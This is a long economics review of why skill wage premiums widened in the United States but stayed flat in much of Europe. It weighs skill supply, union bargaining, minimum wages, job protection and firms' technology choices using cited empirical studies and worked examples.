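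The International Adult Literacy Survey gave adults in many countries the same tests in the mid-1990s, so researchers could check whether a larger supply of skilled workers held pay gaps down. Leuven, Oosterbeek and van Ophem (2004), in *Explaining International Differences in Male Skill Wage Differentials by Differences in Demand and Supply of Skill*, grouped men in 15 countries by measured skill and compared the number in each group with the number employers in that country needed. Differences in this net supply explained about a third of the variation in relative wages between skill groups across countries, and explained the relative wages of low-skilled men even better.

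In *Does Inequality in Skills Explain Inequality of Earnings across Advanced Countries?*, Devroye and Freeman (2001) used the same survey and found that Americans' scores were more spread out than those in continental Europe, but that this accounted for only about 7 per cent of the difference in earnings inequality. Pay varied more among Americans with nearly the same score than among all workers in the European countries they studied.

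These results are less contradictory than they look, because Devroye and Freeman held the reward for skill fixed and changed only how skill was distributed, while Leuven and colleagues let the reward depend on how scarce each kind of worker was. In *Do Cognitive Test Scores Explain Higher U.S. Wage Inequality?*, Blau and Kahn (2005) found that the wider spread of American scores played some part in U.S. wage inequality, but that the higher American reward for education and test scores mattered considerably more. It is still unclear why the reward was higher, and scarcity is only one possible reason.

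*Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used the OECD's later survey of adult skills to compare 22 countries. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 28 per cent more in the United States, the largest gain in any of the countries, and between 12 and 15 per cent more in the Nordic countries. This reward for skill tended to be smaller where more workers belonged to unions, job protection laws were stricter and the public sector was larger.

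All these comparisons concern the size of pay gaps at one time, while the puzzle is about how the gaps changed. Most of the workforce in any year was also there ten years earlier, so the spread of skills among adults changes slowly and is unlikely to explain why American pay gaps widened so much after 1980.

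## Did unions, minimum wages and bargaining hold pay gaps down?

Supply growth leaves some of the puzzle unexplained, especially in Sweden and Denmark, where the college premium fell although the model predicted a rise. In the 1990s many economists thought the way European countries set pay explained the rest. In their view, American employers could cut the wages of less-educated workers when demand for them fell, while unions, minimum wages and welfare benefits kept European employers from doing the same.

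### One cause, two outcomes

The argument uses the same two-skill model, which Acemoglu draws with the number of skilled workers per less-skilled worker on the horizontal axis and the premium on the vertical axis. Supply is a vertical line because the number of graduates in a country is fixed at any moment. Demand slopes downwards because employers use more graduates when graduates are cheaper relative to other workers. SBTC moves the demand line to the right. If wages are free to move, the premium rises until employers want only as many graduates as there are.

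If union contracts or a minimum wage hold the premium at its old level, employers want more graduates per other worker than the country has. Because they can't hire more graduates than there are, they reach the ratio they want by employing fewer of the others. The shift in demand then leaves less-skilled people out of work instead of widening the pay gap.

The model also implies how large the job losses would be. Suppose a country has 30 skilled and 70 less-skilled workers, all employed, and demand shifts in a way that would raise the premium by 20 log points in a free market. If the premium cannot move, the ratio of skilled to less-skilled employment has to rise by 20 × σ log points, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. With σ at 1.4, only 53 of the 70 less-skilled workers keep their jobs, so 17 per cent of the whole workforce is jobless; with σ at 4, 39 per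 cent is. French and German unemployment rose by between four and five percentage points from 1979 to 1992. Even allowing for people who stopped looking for work, a pay floor alone cannot have held back a rise in the premium as large as the American one, unless floors destroy fewer jobs than this model implies.

The best-known statement of the idea is Paul Krugman's, which economists call the Krugman hypothesis. European unemployment had risen from under 3 per cent in 1973 to more than 11 per cent. In the United States it was about 6 per cent, but young men without degrees had lost a fifth or more of their real wages. Krugman (1994) argued in *Technology's Revenge* that technology that favoured skilled workers had caused both trends. American unemployment benefits were small and lasted 26 weeks, and people who lost their jobs often lost their health insurance too, so they took whatever work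 they could get. European benefits let people turn down bad jobs, and regulation made employers less willing to offer them. In *Past and prospective causes of high unemployment*, a paper for a Federal Reserve conference the same year, Krugman was restating what he took to be the conventional wisdom.

The hypothesis makes one claim about pay and another about jobs. The evidence for the first is much better.

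### How bargaining narrows pay

In a country where unions negotiate some people's wages, the spread of pay has a simple breakdown. If u is the share of workers in unions, then

variance of log wages = u × (variance among union workers) + (1 − u) × (variance among others) + u × (1 − u) × (average pay gap between the two groups)²

Union contracts usually allow less variation in pay than non-union employers do. Suppose the variance of log pay is 0.16 among union workers and 0.25 among other workers, and union workers earn 20 log points more on average. The national variance is then 0.24 if 20 per cent of workers are in unions and 0.18 if 80 per cent are. The gap in average pay between the two groups, which critics of unions often mention, adds only 0.006 in either case.

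Blau and Kahn's *International Differences in Male Wage Inequality* (1994) uses this breakdown to explain why the United States should have unusually unequal pay. Few American workers belonged to unions, and American unions mostly bargained with one firm at a time, so two unionised welders in different firms could earn quite different wages. In Sweden and Norway, a national union federation signed an agreement with a national employers' association. Austrian contracts covered whole industries, and German ones usually covered an industry in one state. Governments in Germany, Austria, Italy and Switzerland also extended union contracts to workers outside the unions. By one estimate from 1992, binding industry agreements covered 90 per cent of German workers and 98 per cent of Austrian ones.

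Some countries went further and set out to raise low pay. Sweden's main union federation did so between 1968 and 1974, and inequality fell sharply. From 1975, Italy compensated all workers for inflation with the same sum of money. A flat rise of 50,000 lire a month is 10 per cent for a cleaner on 500,000 and 5 per cent for a technician on a million, so inflation narrowed the percentage gap between them. Italy abandoned the system in 1992, which may help to explain why its 90/10 gap grew almost as fast as the American one between 1986 and 1996, although unions and employers had other ways to restore pay differences before then.

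Blau and Kahn measured how much pay gaps among men in the 1980s differed between the United States and nine other countries. To avoid crediting institutions with differences that came from the workers themselves, they estimated what Austrian men, for example, would earn if the American labour market paid them. They assigned each man the American reward for his schooling and experience. If he earned more than 35 per cent of similar Austrians, they also gave him the unexplained part of pay of an American at the same rank. Any remaining difference between this hypothetical distribution and the American one reflected the mix of workers. The rest of the difference in inequality between the two countries came from how they paid workers.

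| Average amount by which the American gap was wider, log points | 50/10 gap | 90/50 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 58 | 2 |
| From differences in workers' measured characteristics | 21 to 25 | −16 |
| From differences in how the market paid them | 33 to 37 | 18 |

In the raw figures, almost all of the extra American inequality lay between the middle and the bottom, where a pay floor would have its effect. After the adjustment, the American way of paying people also widened the gap between the middle and the top, but only about half as much as the gap between the middle and the bottom. We would expect this if unions and governments elsewhere mainly raised low pay. American unions raised low pay too, but they were less successful than unions elsewhere at narrowing pay gaps among their own members, and much less successful at influencing the pay of non-members.

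This evidence has two weak points. First, the part of pay that measured characteristics do not explain accounts for a large share of the second row of causes, and it may include skills that the surveys missed. To reduce that risk, Blau and Kahn compared white American men with Swedish men in 1984, using better data on hourly pay and actual years of work, and got much the same result. Second, Blau and Kahn tested whether differences in the supply of and demand for skill could explain the pattern and concluded that they could not, but they measured skill by schooling and experience. When Leuven, Oosterbeek and van Ophem used literacy scores instead, supply and demand explained the relative pay of low-skilled men fairly well. The case for institutions in 1994 therefore relied partly on a poor measure of skill.

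### Did institutions change when pay gaps did?

A constant high pay floor can explain why pay gaps are always smaller in Sweden than in the United States. It can explain a difference in trends only if it keeps a shift in demand from widening gaps in Sweden as it does elsewhere, or if the American floor weakened.

The US federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 and lost roughly 30 per cent of its buying power as prices rose. Union membership also fell. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973–1992*, estimated what American wages would have looked like in 1988 if the real minimum wage and the rate of union membership had stayed at their 1979 levels. They compared whole distributions rather than averages to see where in the pay scale each change had its effect. The fall in the real minimum wage explained a substantial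 part of the rise in inequality, especially among women, while the decline of unions mattered more for men. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux judged institutions as important as supply and demand.

Lee (1999), in *Wage Inequality in the United States during the 1980s*, studied the same question by comparing states. The federal minimum wage is higher relative to typical pay in poor states than in rich ones, so when it loses value, inequality at the bottom should grow most in poor states. Lee found that it did, and that the fall in the minimum wage could account for much of the growth in inequality in the lower half of the distribution. Autor, Manning and Smith (2016) repeated the exercise with more years of data and a different statistical method. They still found an effect, but a clearly smaller one.

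Neither study offers much evidence on the upper half of the pay scale, where most of the American widening in the 1980s and 1990s took place. But they do make the puzzle a little smaller. If part of the American increase came from the fall in the real value of the minimum wage, then technology widened pay gaps by less than the American data suggest, and the lack of a similar increase in Europe is less surprising.

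For Europe, Bičáková (2014) describes in *The Trade-off Between Unemployment and Wage Inequality Revisited* how differently three countries set pay. In France, unions negotiate the wages of 90 per cent of workers, though only 10 per cent of workers are union members.

| | France | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in unions, 1990 → 2000, % | 10 → 10 | 39 → 31 | 15 → 13 |
| Workers under union contracts, 1990 → 2000, % | over 90 → over 90 | over 40 → over 30 | 18 → 14 |
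| Minimum wage as a share of the median wage, 1990 → 2000, % | 52 → 56 | none → 41 | 36 → 36 |
| 90/10 wage ratio, early 1990s → early 2000s | 3.3 → 3.0 | 3.4 → 3.5 | 4.3 → 4.7 |

France is the one large country where the gap narrowed over two decades, and its minimum wage, about 46 per cent of the median in 1967, rose relative to the median for even longer. Bičáková cites a study by Koeniger, Leonardi and Nunziata of eleven OECD countries between 1973 and 1998. They attribute a 15 per cent reduction in male wage inequality in France to the minimum wage and stricter job protection, and a 13 per cent increase in Britain and the United States to weaker unions and, in the United States, a lower minimum wage. The direction of these effects is hard to dispute, but the estimates of each institution's contribution are rough, because the study covers only eleven countries and several institutions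 often change together.

Germany offers a test of what happens when bargaining rules loosen. Union contracts covered nine in ten workers there in the early 1990s and cover about half now, as firms left employers' associations and new ones never joined. Low wages began to fall behind middle wages in the same decade that coverage began to fall. Technology fits that timing less well, because computers had reached German workplaces well before.

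### Nordic bargaining and the pay of different workplaces

The Nordic countries compress pay more than any others, apparently without reducing employment. In the late 1990s, the least-educated quarter of Swedes were about as likely to work as the least-educated quarter of Americans. In *Income Equality in the Nordic Countries*, Mogstad, Salvanes and Torsvik (2025) reviewed the competing explanations for low Nordic inequality. They concluded that the main source is a narrow spread of hourly wages, with a low reward for education and skill, and that coordinated bargaining within and between industries appears to produce it. They gave less weight to the more popular explanations, which are taxes and generous benefits, public services such as childcare that help people work, and schools that leave everyone with similar skills.

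In Norway and Sweden the exporting industries settle wages first, and the rest of the economy broadly follows. The settlement reflects what exporters can afford, so unions have a reason not to push wages so high that their members' employers lose sales to foreign competitors. A union that bargains alone with a bus company can ignore foreign competition. Coordinated bargaining might therefore compress pay with fewer job losses than a wage floor set without regard to employment. But it is hard to copy, because employers and unions must be organised widely enough to maintain a national wage norm.

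Industry-wide agreements also limit how much pay differs between firms. If a contract fixes the hourly rate for electricians, a struggling firm cannot survive by paying its electricians badly, and a very profitable one saves money because it need not share its gains. This limit hardly matters in the two-skill model, where competition gives equally skilled people the same wage wherever they work, but it matters a lot in practice. Suppose two workplaces each employ a cleaner at $12 an hour and an engineer at $24, so all of the inequality is inside workplaces. If one firm raises both wages by half and the other does not, engineers still earn twice as much as cleaners in each workplace, but inequality in the country as a whole rises.

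Tomaskovic-Devey, Rainey and colleagues (2020), in *Rising Between-Workplace Inequalities in High-Income Countries*, used administrative records covering more than two billion job-years in 14 countries to measure how much of earnings inequality lies between workplaces. This share grew in almost all of the countries and shrank in none. It was smaller and grew less where institutions protected workers more strongly, and it grew faster where those protections weakened.

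Pay gaps between firms widened nearly everywhere, which fits a common cause such as technology or the contracting-out of cleaning and catering, and national rules affected how far they widened. That is roughly the institutional argument. But skilled people increasingly work in the same firms, so some of the growth in pay gaps between workplaces reflects differences between kinds of worker, which the canonical model can accommodate. Countries that weakened job protection may also have made other changes at the same time that affected pay gaps.

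### Did Europe lose the jobs?

If Krugman was right, less-skilled Europeans should have lost work relative to other Europeans, and by more than their American counterparts did.

Card, Kramarz and Lemieux (1996), in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment*, compared age and education groups in the United States, Canada and France over the 1980s. They argued that the same forces were hurting less-skilled workers in all three countries. The relative pay of these workers fell most in the United States, somewhat less in Canada, and not at all in France, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that relative employment changed differently across countries, but they found little sign of this, even though French employers faced the highest relative cost of employing less-skilled workers.

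France is the best place to look for the effect, so its absence there is a serious problem for the hypothesis. Only about half of the least-educated French had jobs in the late 1990s, which is a partial defence. But the hypothesis is about changes in employment, and a low level in the late 1990s does not show that what happened in the 1980s caused it.

Jackman, Layard and colleagues (1997) argued in *European versus US unemployment* that if demand shifts towards skilled workers and their relative pay can't rise, employers should be short of them and unemployment among the skilled should fall. In Europe, however, it rose. Their model splits the change in a country's unemployment between shifts in the demand for and supply of skill, shifts in the relative wages that skilled and unskilled workers require, and general wage pressure (a push for higher pay across the whole workforce). They concluded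 that general wage pressure was almost certainly why British unemployment had risen relative to American since the 1970s. In five other European countries, the two skill-related causes explained none of the increase over the same period.

Krueger and Pischke (1997), in *Observations and Conjectures on the U.S. Employment Miracle*, reached a similar conclusion. They thought flexible wages probably helped the United States find work for its fast-growing population, especially women. But employment in many European countries grew slowly across all skill groups, which rigid relative wages could not fully explain, and much of the American adjustment happened without any change in real wages. They suspected that restrictions on the markets for goods and services were also holding back jobs in Europe. Limits on shop opening hours, for example, would reduce a supermarket's need for managers as well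 as cashiers.

Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, the share of adults in work rose from 65 to 72 per cent in the United States but stayed at about 66 per cent in Germany, and the United States added far more service jobs. In *Skill Compression, Wage Differentials and Employment*, Freeman and Schettkat (2000) asked whether Germany's narrow pay gaps had eliminated the low-skilled jobs it seemed to lack. They used the adult literacy survey of the 1990s and counted German apprenticeships as schooling, which most international statistics do not.

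Freeman and Schettkat's first finding supports Krugman. The economists Stephen Nickell and Brian Bell had argued that German pay varied less because German skills varied less, with few people at the very bottom. Freeman and Schettkat confirmed that the least skilled Germans were much more skilled than the least skilled Americans, with the lowest 5 per cent scoring 77 points higher. Yet when they gave one country the other's mix of skills in their calculations, the difference in wage dispersion changed by only 10 to 17 per cent. The rest presumably came from the way Germany set wages.

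Unemployed Germans scored only modestly below Germans with jobs on the skills test, which does not fit the idea that high pay floors shut the least skilled out of work. In the United States, the unemployed scored far below the employed. A German at the fifth percentile of the unemployed did as well on the test as an American at the 40th.

The comparison between Germany and the United States is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. A wage floor prices workers out of jobs when it is high relative to what they can do, and the German floor was higher than the American one. A jobless German might therefore be as skilled as the average American and still be too expensive for a German employer. The comparison within Germany is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, although there is some support for it. The chance of having a job rose somewhat more steeply with literacy in Germany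 than in the United States. But Germany had very few people at the low end of literacy, where this mattered, so raising their employment could not have closed much of the employment gap.

An older objection is that European institutions were similar in the 1960s and the 1980s, yet Europe had full employment in the 1960s. Jackman (1998), in *European Unemployment*, quotes Nickell asking how institutions could have anything to do with unemployment in that case. Krugman's argument can explain this, because a pay floor does no harm until demand for low-paid workers falls. But the objection also suggests a rival cause, weak spending. The United States cut taxes and ran large deficits in the early 1980s, while most European governments kept to orthodox budgets and tight money. Weak spending would put graduates and labourers out of work alike, which is closer to what happened.

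### Later tests

Evidence since then has been mixed, partly because the studies compare different things. Patrick Puhani, cited in Bičáková's review, found that the hypothesis holds in a comparison of Germany and the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Lawrence Kahn studied 15 OECD countries and found that stronger unions raised the relative wages of less-skilled men and lowered their relative employment. Daniel Oesch studied 21 countries in the 1990s and found no sign that minimum wages or compressed pay reduced low-skilled employment, but he did not allow for fixed differences between countries, which could hide an effect.

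Bičáková's study covers France, Britain and the United States in each year from 1990 to 2002. She objects that Card and colleagues inferred rigidity from how wages and employment responded to shocks, although those responses also depend on how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for another. She therefore estimated both rigidity and ease of substitution. She measures flexibility as the share of a change in the market-clearing wage that is passed through to actual pay. When a group's market-clearing wage fell by 10 per cent, its actual wage fell by 8.4 per cent in Britain and the United States and by 8.0 per cent in France. Near the bottom of the pay scale, the falls were 9.6 per cent in Britain, 8.3 per cent in the United States and 7.4 per cent in France.

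Bičáková counts this as support for Krugman, but the support is limited. The average difference between France and the United States is less than half a percentage point for every 10, which is small for a theory that has to explain why pay gaps grew in one country and shrank in the other.

Bičáková's more useful contribution concerns people who stop looking for work. Krugman's version assumes that less-skilled Americans accept lower wages. If some decide the work isn't worth it, they leave the labour force and are not counted as unemployed. Bičáková found that participation did respond to wages in all three countries, especially among women, and she thinks falling relative pay probably explains the growing number of British men who were neither working nor looking. Flexible wages therefore also reduce employment, and unemployment rates understate the loss in countries that have them.

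### Why a pay floor might cost few jobs

Defenders of the institutional explanation have several ways to reconcile high pay floors with the missing job losses.

Acemoglu suggests that wage compression may also work inside education groups. If a contract makes a firm pay every new engineering graduate the same, the firm will hire the good ones and leave the weaker ones unemployed. That would explain why graduate unemployment rose along with everyone else's. But Bičáková cites a direct test by Bernd Fitzenberger and Alfred Garloff, who looked at West German groups of similar workers and found no support for a trade-off between the spread of pay within a group and its unemployment.

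Unions may bargain over jobs as well as wages. A firm that has agreed to keep 500 people at a high wage employs more than it would choose to at that wage, so it is no longer on its labour demand curve and the simple diagram doesn't predict its behaviour. Acemoglu mentioned this possibility but knew of no one who had used it to compare countries.

The most influential reply is that employers have power over wages. Suppose a restaurant pays ten cooks $10 an hour, and can attract an eleventh only by offering $11, which it would then have to pay everybody. Its hourly wage bill would rise from $100 to $121. The eleventh cook would cost $21 but add only $18 worth of meals, so the restaurant stays at ten. If the law sets a minimum wage of $11, the restaurant has to pay its ten cooks $110 anyway. An eleventh would add only $11 to the bill, so the restaurant hires one. Pay and employment both rise,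 as long as the minimum stays below the value a cook adds. If the minimum were $19, the restaurant would start to sack cooks.

Germany's first national minimum wage, introduced in 2015, is a good test because it reached a large group of low-paid workers at once. Dustmann, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage*, found that it raised these workers' wages without lowering their employment. Some of the gain came from workers moving to larger, better-paying firms. Britain raised its minimum from 41 per cent of median hourly pay in 2000 to two-thirds by 2024, and unemployment was lower in 2024 than in 1999, when the policy began. Much else changed in those 25 years, so this does not prove that the policy was harmless to employment, but large losses of low-paid jobs would have been hard to miss.

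If this reply is right and wage floors can compress wages with little loss of employment, institutions may well explain why European pay gaps stayed narrow, but something else has to explain European unemployment. Krugman's argument that American inequality and European unemployment have the same cause would then no longer hold.

Acemoglu inferred from his calculation that demand for skill had grown more slowly in Denmark than in the United States. That inference holds only if Danish employers were on their demand curves, in which case a wage floor would have reduced employment among less-skilled people. If bargaining narrowed Danish pay without reducing their employment, demand for skill could have grown as fast as in the United States and the calculation would have given the same result.

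## Did firms elsewhere choose different technology and training?

The supply and wage-setting explanations both assume that technology shifts the demand for skill by the same amount in every rich country. Acemoglu dropped that assumption after his supply calculation failed for Belgium, Denmark and Sweden. He thought it most likely that firms in different countries had access to the same technologies but different reasons to adopt them.

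### Inventors follow the workforce

The two-skill model takes technology as given, but Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, asked what makes an invention profitable. A machine or a program costs a lot to develop and little to copy, so an inventor earns more from one that many people can use. When a country has more graduates, tools for graduates have a larger market, and firms put more research into them. Economists call this directed technical change.

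A larger supply of graduates also lowers the price of what they produce, which reduces the reward for improving their tools. In Acemoglu's model, the larger market for those tools outweighs the lower prices whenever the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above one.

A surge of graduates should therefore lower the college premium at first, because tools take time to change, and raise it again as new ones appear. If technology responds strongly enough, the premium ends up higher than it started. In the United States, the ratio of college-educated to other workers grew by 2.7 per cent a year between 1940 and 1970 and by 5.2 per cent a year in the 1970s. The premium fell by 10 log points between 1971 and 1979, but by 1987 it was 2 log points above its 1971 level. With suitable parameters, the model produces a fall of 11 per cent and then a rise to about 2.5 per cent above the starting point. Acemoglu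 concedes that the parameters are arbitrary and that small changes in them alter the results a great deal, so the exercise shows only that the explanation is possible.

The theory also fits the rise in within-group inequality in the 1970s, when the premium was falling. A single price of skill could not explain both. Suppose the new tools suit able people, with or without a degree. The extra graduates lower the pay of able and less able graduates alike, so they don't narrow the gap between them, and the new tools start to widen it straight away.

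Whether directed technical change can explain flat premiums in Europe depends on where inventors sell their technology. If they sell everywhere, all countries get the same tools and the demand for skill shifts equally. If they sell mostly at home, technology should favour graduates less in countries where graduate numbers grew slowly. That would fit Denmark, where the relative supply of graduates barely grew by Acemoglu's figures, but not Sweden, where it grew faster than in the United States. Rich countries also buy much of their technology from abroad, so it is more useful to look for differences in the firms that use it.

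### A pay floor can make a worker worth investing in

In his later paper on cross-country trends, Acemoglu argued that high minimum pay could make European firms equip low-paid workers better than American firms did. In his example, a worker produces 10, or 20 if the firm makes an investment that costs 6, and is paid half of what he produces. The firm earns 5 without the investment and 4 with it, so it doesn't invest. A minimum wage of 9 reduces its profit without the investment to 1, which makes investing more profitable.

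| | Profit without the investment | Profit with the investment |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage | 10 − 5 = 5 | 20 − 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Minimum wage of 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 20 − 10 − 6 = 4 |

The investment adds 10 and costs 6, so it benefits the economy as a whole. Without a minimum wage, the firm turns it down because it would pay the full cost but keep only half the gain, or 5. With the minimum wage, the firm already pays 9 to a worker who produces 10. If it invests, the wage rises only to 10, so the firm keeps 9 of the extra 10. In this example, a minimum wage between 6 and 14 leads the firm to invest. Above 14, the firm would lose money even with the investment, so the job disappears.

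Only something that changes over time can explain a difference in trends. Suppose the investment used to cost 4. American firms would then have made it for everyone, since their profit on even the less skilled worker would have been 6 with it and 5 without it. When the cost rises to 6, they stop making it for the less skilled worker, and his wage falls from 10 to 5. They still make it for a skilled worker who produces 20 without it and 40 with it, because the firm's half of the gain is 10. In the United States, the skilled worker's pay goes from twice the less skilled worker's to four times. Under a minimum wage of 9, firms keep investing in both workers and the ratio stays at two.

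For this to work, three things must be true. First, firms and workers must share the profits of a job. In a fully competitive market, workers already earn everything they add, so a higher wage floor would eliminate their jobs. Wages do tend to be higher in more profitable firms, with or without unions. Second, firms must be able to choose which workers their technology suits, and they must pay for it before they settle wages. Third, European rules must raise low pay above what workers would otherwise get, and most economists accept that they do.

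The theory may also explain why unemployment in Europe rose among graduates too. A pay floor makes low-paid workers less profitable, so firms create fewer jobs. In the model, firms create jobs without knowing who will fill them, so work becomes harder to find for everyone. But Acemoglu notes that if firms could recruit skilled and unskilled workers separately, only unskilled unemployment would rise, and in practice employers often advertise for graduates.

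The direct evidence is thin. Acemoglu wrote that there was "no micro evidence" for the mechanism and suggested checking whether European firms gave unskilled workers the computers and computer-controlled machines that American firms seldom gave them. His model also requires new technology to have become more expensive, an odd assumption for the 1980s, when computers were getting much cheaper. He defends this assumption by citing the slowdown in productivity growth.

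Doepke and Gaetani object that Germany introduced a minimum wage only recently, but union contracts already set pay floors for most German workers, which weakens the objection. A more serious problem is that firms can respond to expensive labour by replacing it. A supermarket that has to pay its cashiers more might buy them faster tills or install self-service ones instead. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* itself suggests that a large push for higher wages, like the one in continental Europe in the 1970s, may lead to technology that favours capital over labour.

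### Job protection and skills learned at work

Firms also choose how much to train workers, and Doepke and Gaetani argue that this choice explains much of the difference between the United States and Germany. Most American employers can dismiss workers at any time. German employers can dismiss regular staff only for certain reasons, and they must give older and long-serving workers special protection during layoffs.

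In one model, a firm can create a job in which the worker keeps learning, or a cheaper one in which the worker learns nothing. People who lose their jobs also lose some of their skills, and less-educated workers lose more. For example, a machine operator who knows one factory's presses can take less of that skill to a new employer than an accountant can. Training the operator is therefore worthwhile only if both the firm and the operator expect the job to last.

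Doepke and Gaetani then suppose that jobs everywhere became less stable because firms more often suffered temporary drops in their workers' output. American firms respond by dismissing people and creating fewer jobs that teach skills to workers without degrees. The college premium rises because less-educated workers end up less skilled than their predecessors. German firms find dismissal expensive, so they keep their workers and continue to train them.

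The main evidence is how long people stay with one employer. Doepke and Gaetani used surveys that follow American and German households for decades, and measured the share of men aged 45 to 54 who had been with the same employer for at least 20 years. In the United States the share fell from about 42 per cent in 1981 to about 35 per cent in 2013, with declines among both graduates and less-educated men. Among less-educated German men it was slightly above the American level in 1984, rose substantially, and was back at its 1984 level by 2013. Among German graduates it fell. The theory predicts this difference because graduates can take their skills to another employer after a setback, while less-educated men depend on the law to keep their jobs.

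Less-educated men also gain more from long service than college graduates do. In the United States between 1981 and 1995, high-school graduates with 20 years at one firm earned about 27 log points more than similar men without such long service, compared with 18 for college graduates. In Germany the difference was 10 log points for less-educated men and slightly negative for graduates. Firms tend to keep their better workers, so these figures overstate what people learn by staying, but the difference between the education groups remains after correcting for this.

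To measure the effect, Doepke and Gaetani fitted the model to American data for about 1980 and 2010. They represented German law as a cost of dismissing a worker, equal to 40 per cent of output in the first year and rising with length of service. They chose that level to match the share of long-serving German men in the 1980s. The table shows the college premium in log points.

| | No dismissal cost ("United States") | Dismissal cost ("Germany") |
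|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 32 | 32 |
| 2010, with less stable jobs only | 43 | 33 |
| 2010, with less stable jobs and SBTC | 59 | 47 |

The American premium rises by 27 log points, and less stable jobs alone produce 11 of them, or 41 per cent. Nearly all of that effect comes from firms creating fewer learning jobs. If the mix of jobs stays as it was in 1980, less stable jobs raise the premium by only 2 log points. In the German version of the model, the full rise is 15 log points, so job protection removes nearly half of the American rise.

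The model leaves much unexplained, since it still predicts a rise of 15 log points in the German premium that did not happen. In Doepke and Gaetani's figures by age, the model predicts a rise of about 14 log points at every age. The actual premium rose by 13 among men aged 25 to 34, but it fell by 3 among those aged 35 to 44 and by 5 among those aged 45 to 54. Something else must have held down the premium among older men. It was probably not a faster-growing supply of graduates, since the German supply followed the American one closely.

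The 41 per cent figure is also an upper estimate from a model. Nobody has measured the setbacks directly, and Doepke and Gaetani infer how common they became from the fall in long service. The model correctly shows the American premium rising first among young men and only later among older ones, although it was not fitted to that pattern. But a scarcity of young graduates or an improvement in their skills would produce the same pattern.

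Job protection also has drawbacks in the model. Firms hire less, and the yearly chance of finding a job falls from 80 per cent to about 74 per cent. Output is still higher than without protection, because fewer skills go to waste when jobs become less stable. Doepke and Gaetani caution that they left out other drawbacks, such as firms' reluctance to adopt risky technologies when they cannot easily lay off staff.

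### Why so many British graduates did not lower the premium

In 1993, 11 per cent of working-age people in Britain had a degree. The share had doubled by 2006 and tripled by 2016. Yet the typical graduate's pay relative to that of the typical worker with secondary schooling barely changed, according to *The UK as a Technological Follower* (Blundell, Green and Jin, 2021).

Changes in the mix of graduates may have hidden a fall in the graduate wage premium. Blundell and colleagues tested this by assuming the worst case, that all the extra graduates were the lowest-paid ones, and removing them. Between people born in the late 1960s and those born in the late 1970s, the share with a degree rose from 16 to 34 per cent, but even in this case the premium fell by no more than about 5 per cent. For people born in the late 1980s, the largest possible fall was about 15 per cent.

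Blundell and colleagues compared 19 British regions and found almost no connection between growth in the relative supply of graduates and the change in the graduate premium. Among people aged 30 to 34, the hours worked by graduates relative to others roughly tripled in Northern Ireland between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s and grew about four and a half times in London. If demand for graduates had grown steadily, the premium should have risen least where their numbers grew most. Taken literally, the two-skill model would mean that this lack of connection arose because graduates and other workers are almost perfect substitutes and technology had little or no skill bias, neither of which Blundell and colleagues find believable. They also consider it improbable that demand happened to speed up and slow down in step with supply for more than twenty years.

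Their own explanation is that firms can choose between two ways of organising work. In a centralised firm, managers make the decisions and everyone else carries out narrow tasks. In a decentralised firm, which relies on information technology, workers coordinate with one another and make more decisions themselves. Graduates are better at this, so decentralised firms employ more of them.

A simplified example shows why the premium stays flat. Suppose a centralised team needs one graduate and four other workers, a decentralised team needs two of each, and either team produces output worth 120. If both kinds of team exist and break even, a graduate must earn 40 and another worker 20, since 40 + 4 × 20 and 2 × 40 + 2 × 20 both equal 120. With 20 graduates and 50 other workers, the economy has ten centralised teams and five decentralised ones. If six of the other workers take degrees, it has six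 centralised teams and ten decentralised ones, and the wages are still 40 and 20. If graduates' pay alone fell to 36, each decentralised team would make a profit of 8, and firms would set up more of them until competition for graduates raised their pay back to 40. Extra graduates begin to lower the premium only once every team is decentralised.

Blundell and colleagues argue that Britain had this choice because American firms had already developed the new methods. In 1980, 22 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 64 had some higher education, the largest share in the OECD, so inventors had the strongest reason to design for graduates there. Britain had far fewer graduates, and its firms had little use for such methods until the universities expanded. The share of business investment going into information technology then grew by 88 per cent in Britain in the 1990s, compared with 37 per cent in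 the United States.

They acknowledge that the flat premium is not evidence for their model, because they built the model to produce it. But the model also implies that graduates should make up a growing share of managers while a shrinking share of graduates work as managers, because decentralised firms use graduates throughout the workforce. If technology had made graduates better managers, the premium would have stayed flat only if a larger share of them had gone into management. Among people aged 30 to 34, the share of managers with a degree rose from about 25 per cent in the early 1990s to more than 50 per cent after 2010. The share of graduates who were managers fell from 23 to 19 per cent.

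Blundell and colleagues also used a national survey of workplaces, conducted in 1998, 2004 and 2011, in which employees rated their influence over their tasks, their pace and how they did their work. Reported influence was about a tenth of a standard deviation higher where the share of graduates in the local workforce was ten percentage points higher, and the difference was larger for employees without degrees. Graduates may move to places with modern firms, so Blundell and colleagues predicted each area's graduate share from the size of its 1970s baby boom and the education of the parents' generation, and found much the same result. Reported influence rose by about 0.6 of a standard deviation between 1998 and 2011, but even the whole tripling of the graduate share would account for only about a third of that rise.

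Blundell and colleagues study only the years after 1992, so they miss an important part of the cross-country puzzle: in the 1980s the premium rose substantially in Britain but not in much of continental Europe. They found eleven OECD countries, including Britain, that started behind the United States and then quickly expanded higher education between 1997 and 2010. The premium had no clear trend in seven of them, rose in Spain and South Korea, and fell in Norway and Sweden. A fall is consistent with the theory if all the firms in a country have already switched to the new methods. The theory is therefore hard to refute with wages alone, so the evidence on managers and workplaces matters.

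### Capital and taxes

Paul Beaudry and David Green argued in 2003 that the American and German skill premiums diverged partly because the two countries accumulated physical capital at different rates relative to skills. In their model, a new technology increases the demand for capital, and the resulting scarcity hurts less-educated workers most. Germany had more capital relative to its skilled workforce, so less-educated workers' pay held up better there. Their model is close to the opposite of Krusell and colleagues', in which more equipment widens the gap because it complements skilled workers. Both could be right if buildings and ordinary machines help unskilled workers while computers mostly help skilled ones. In that case, total capital per worker would not predict whether the gap widens or narrows.

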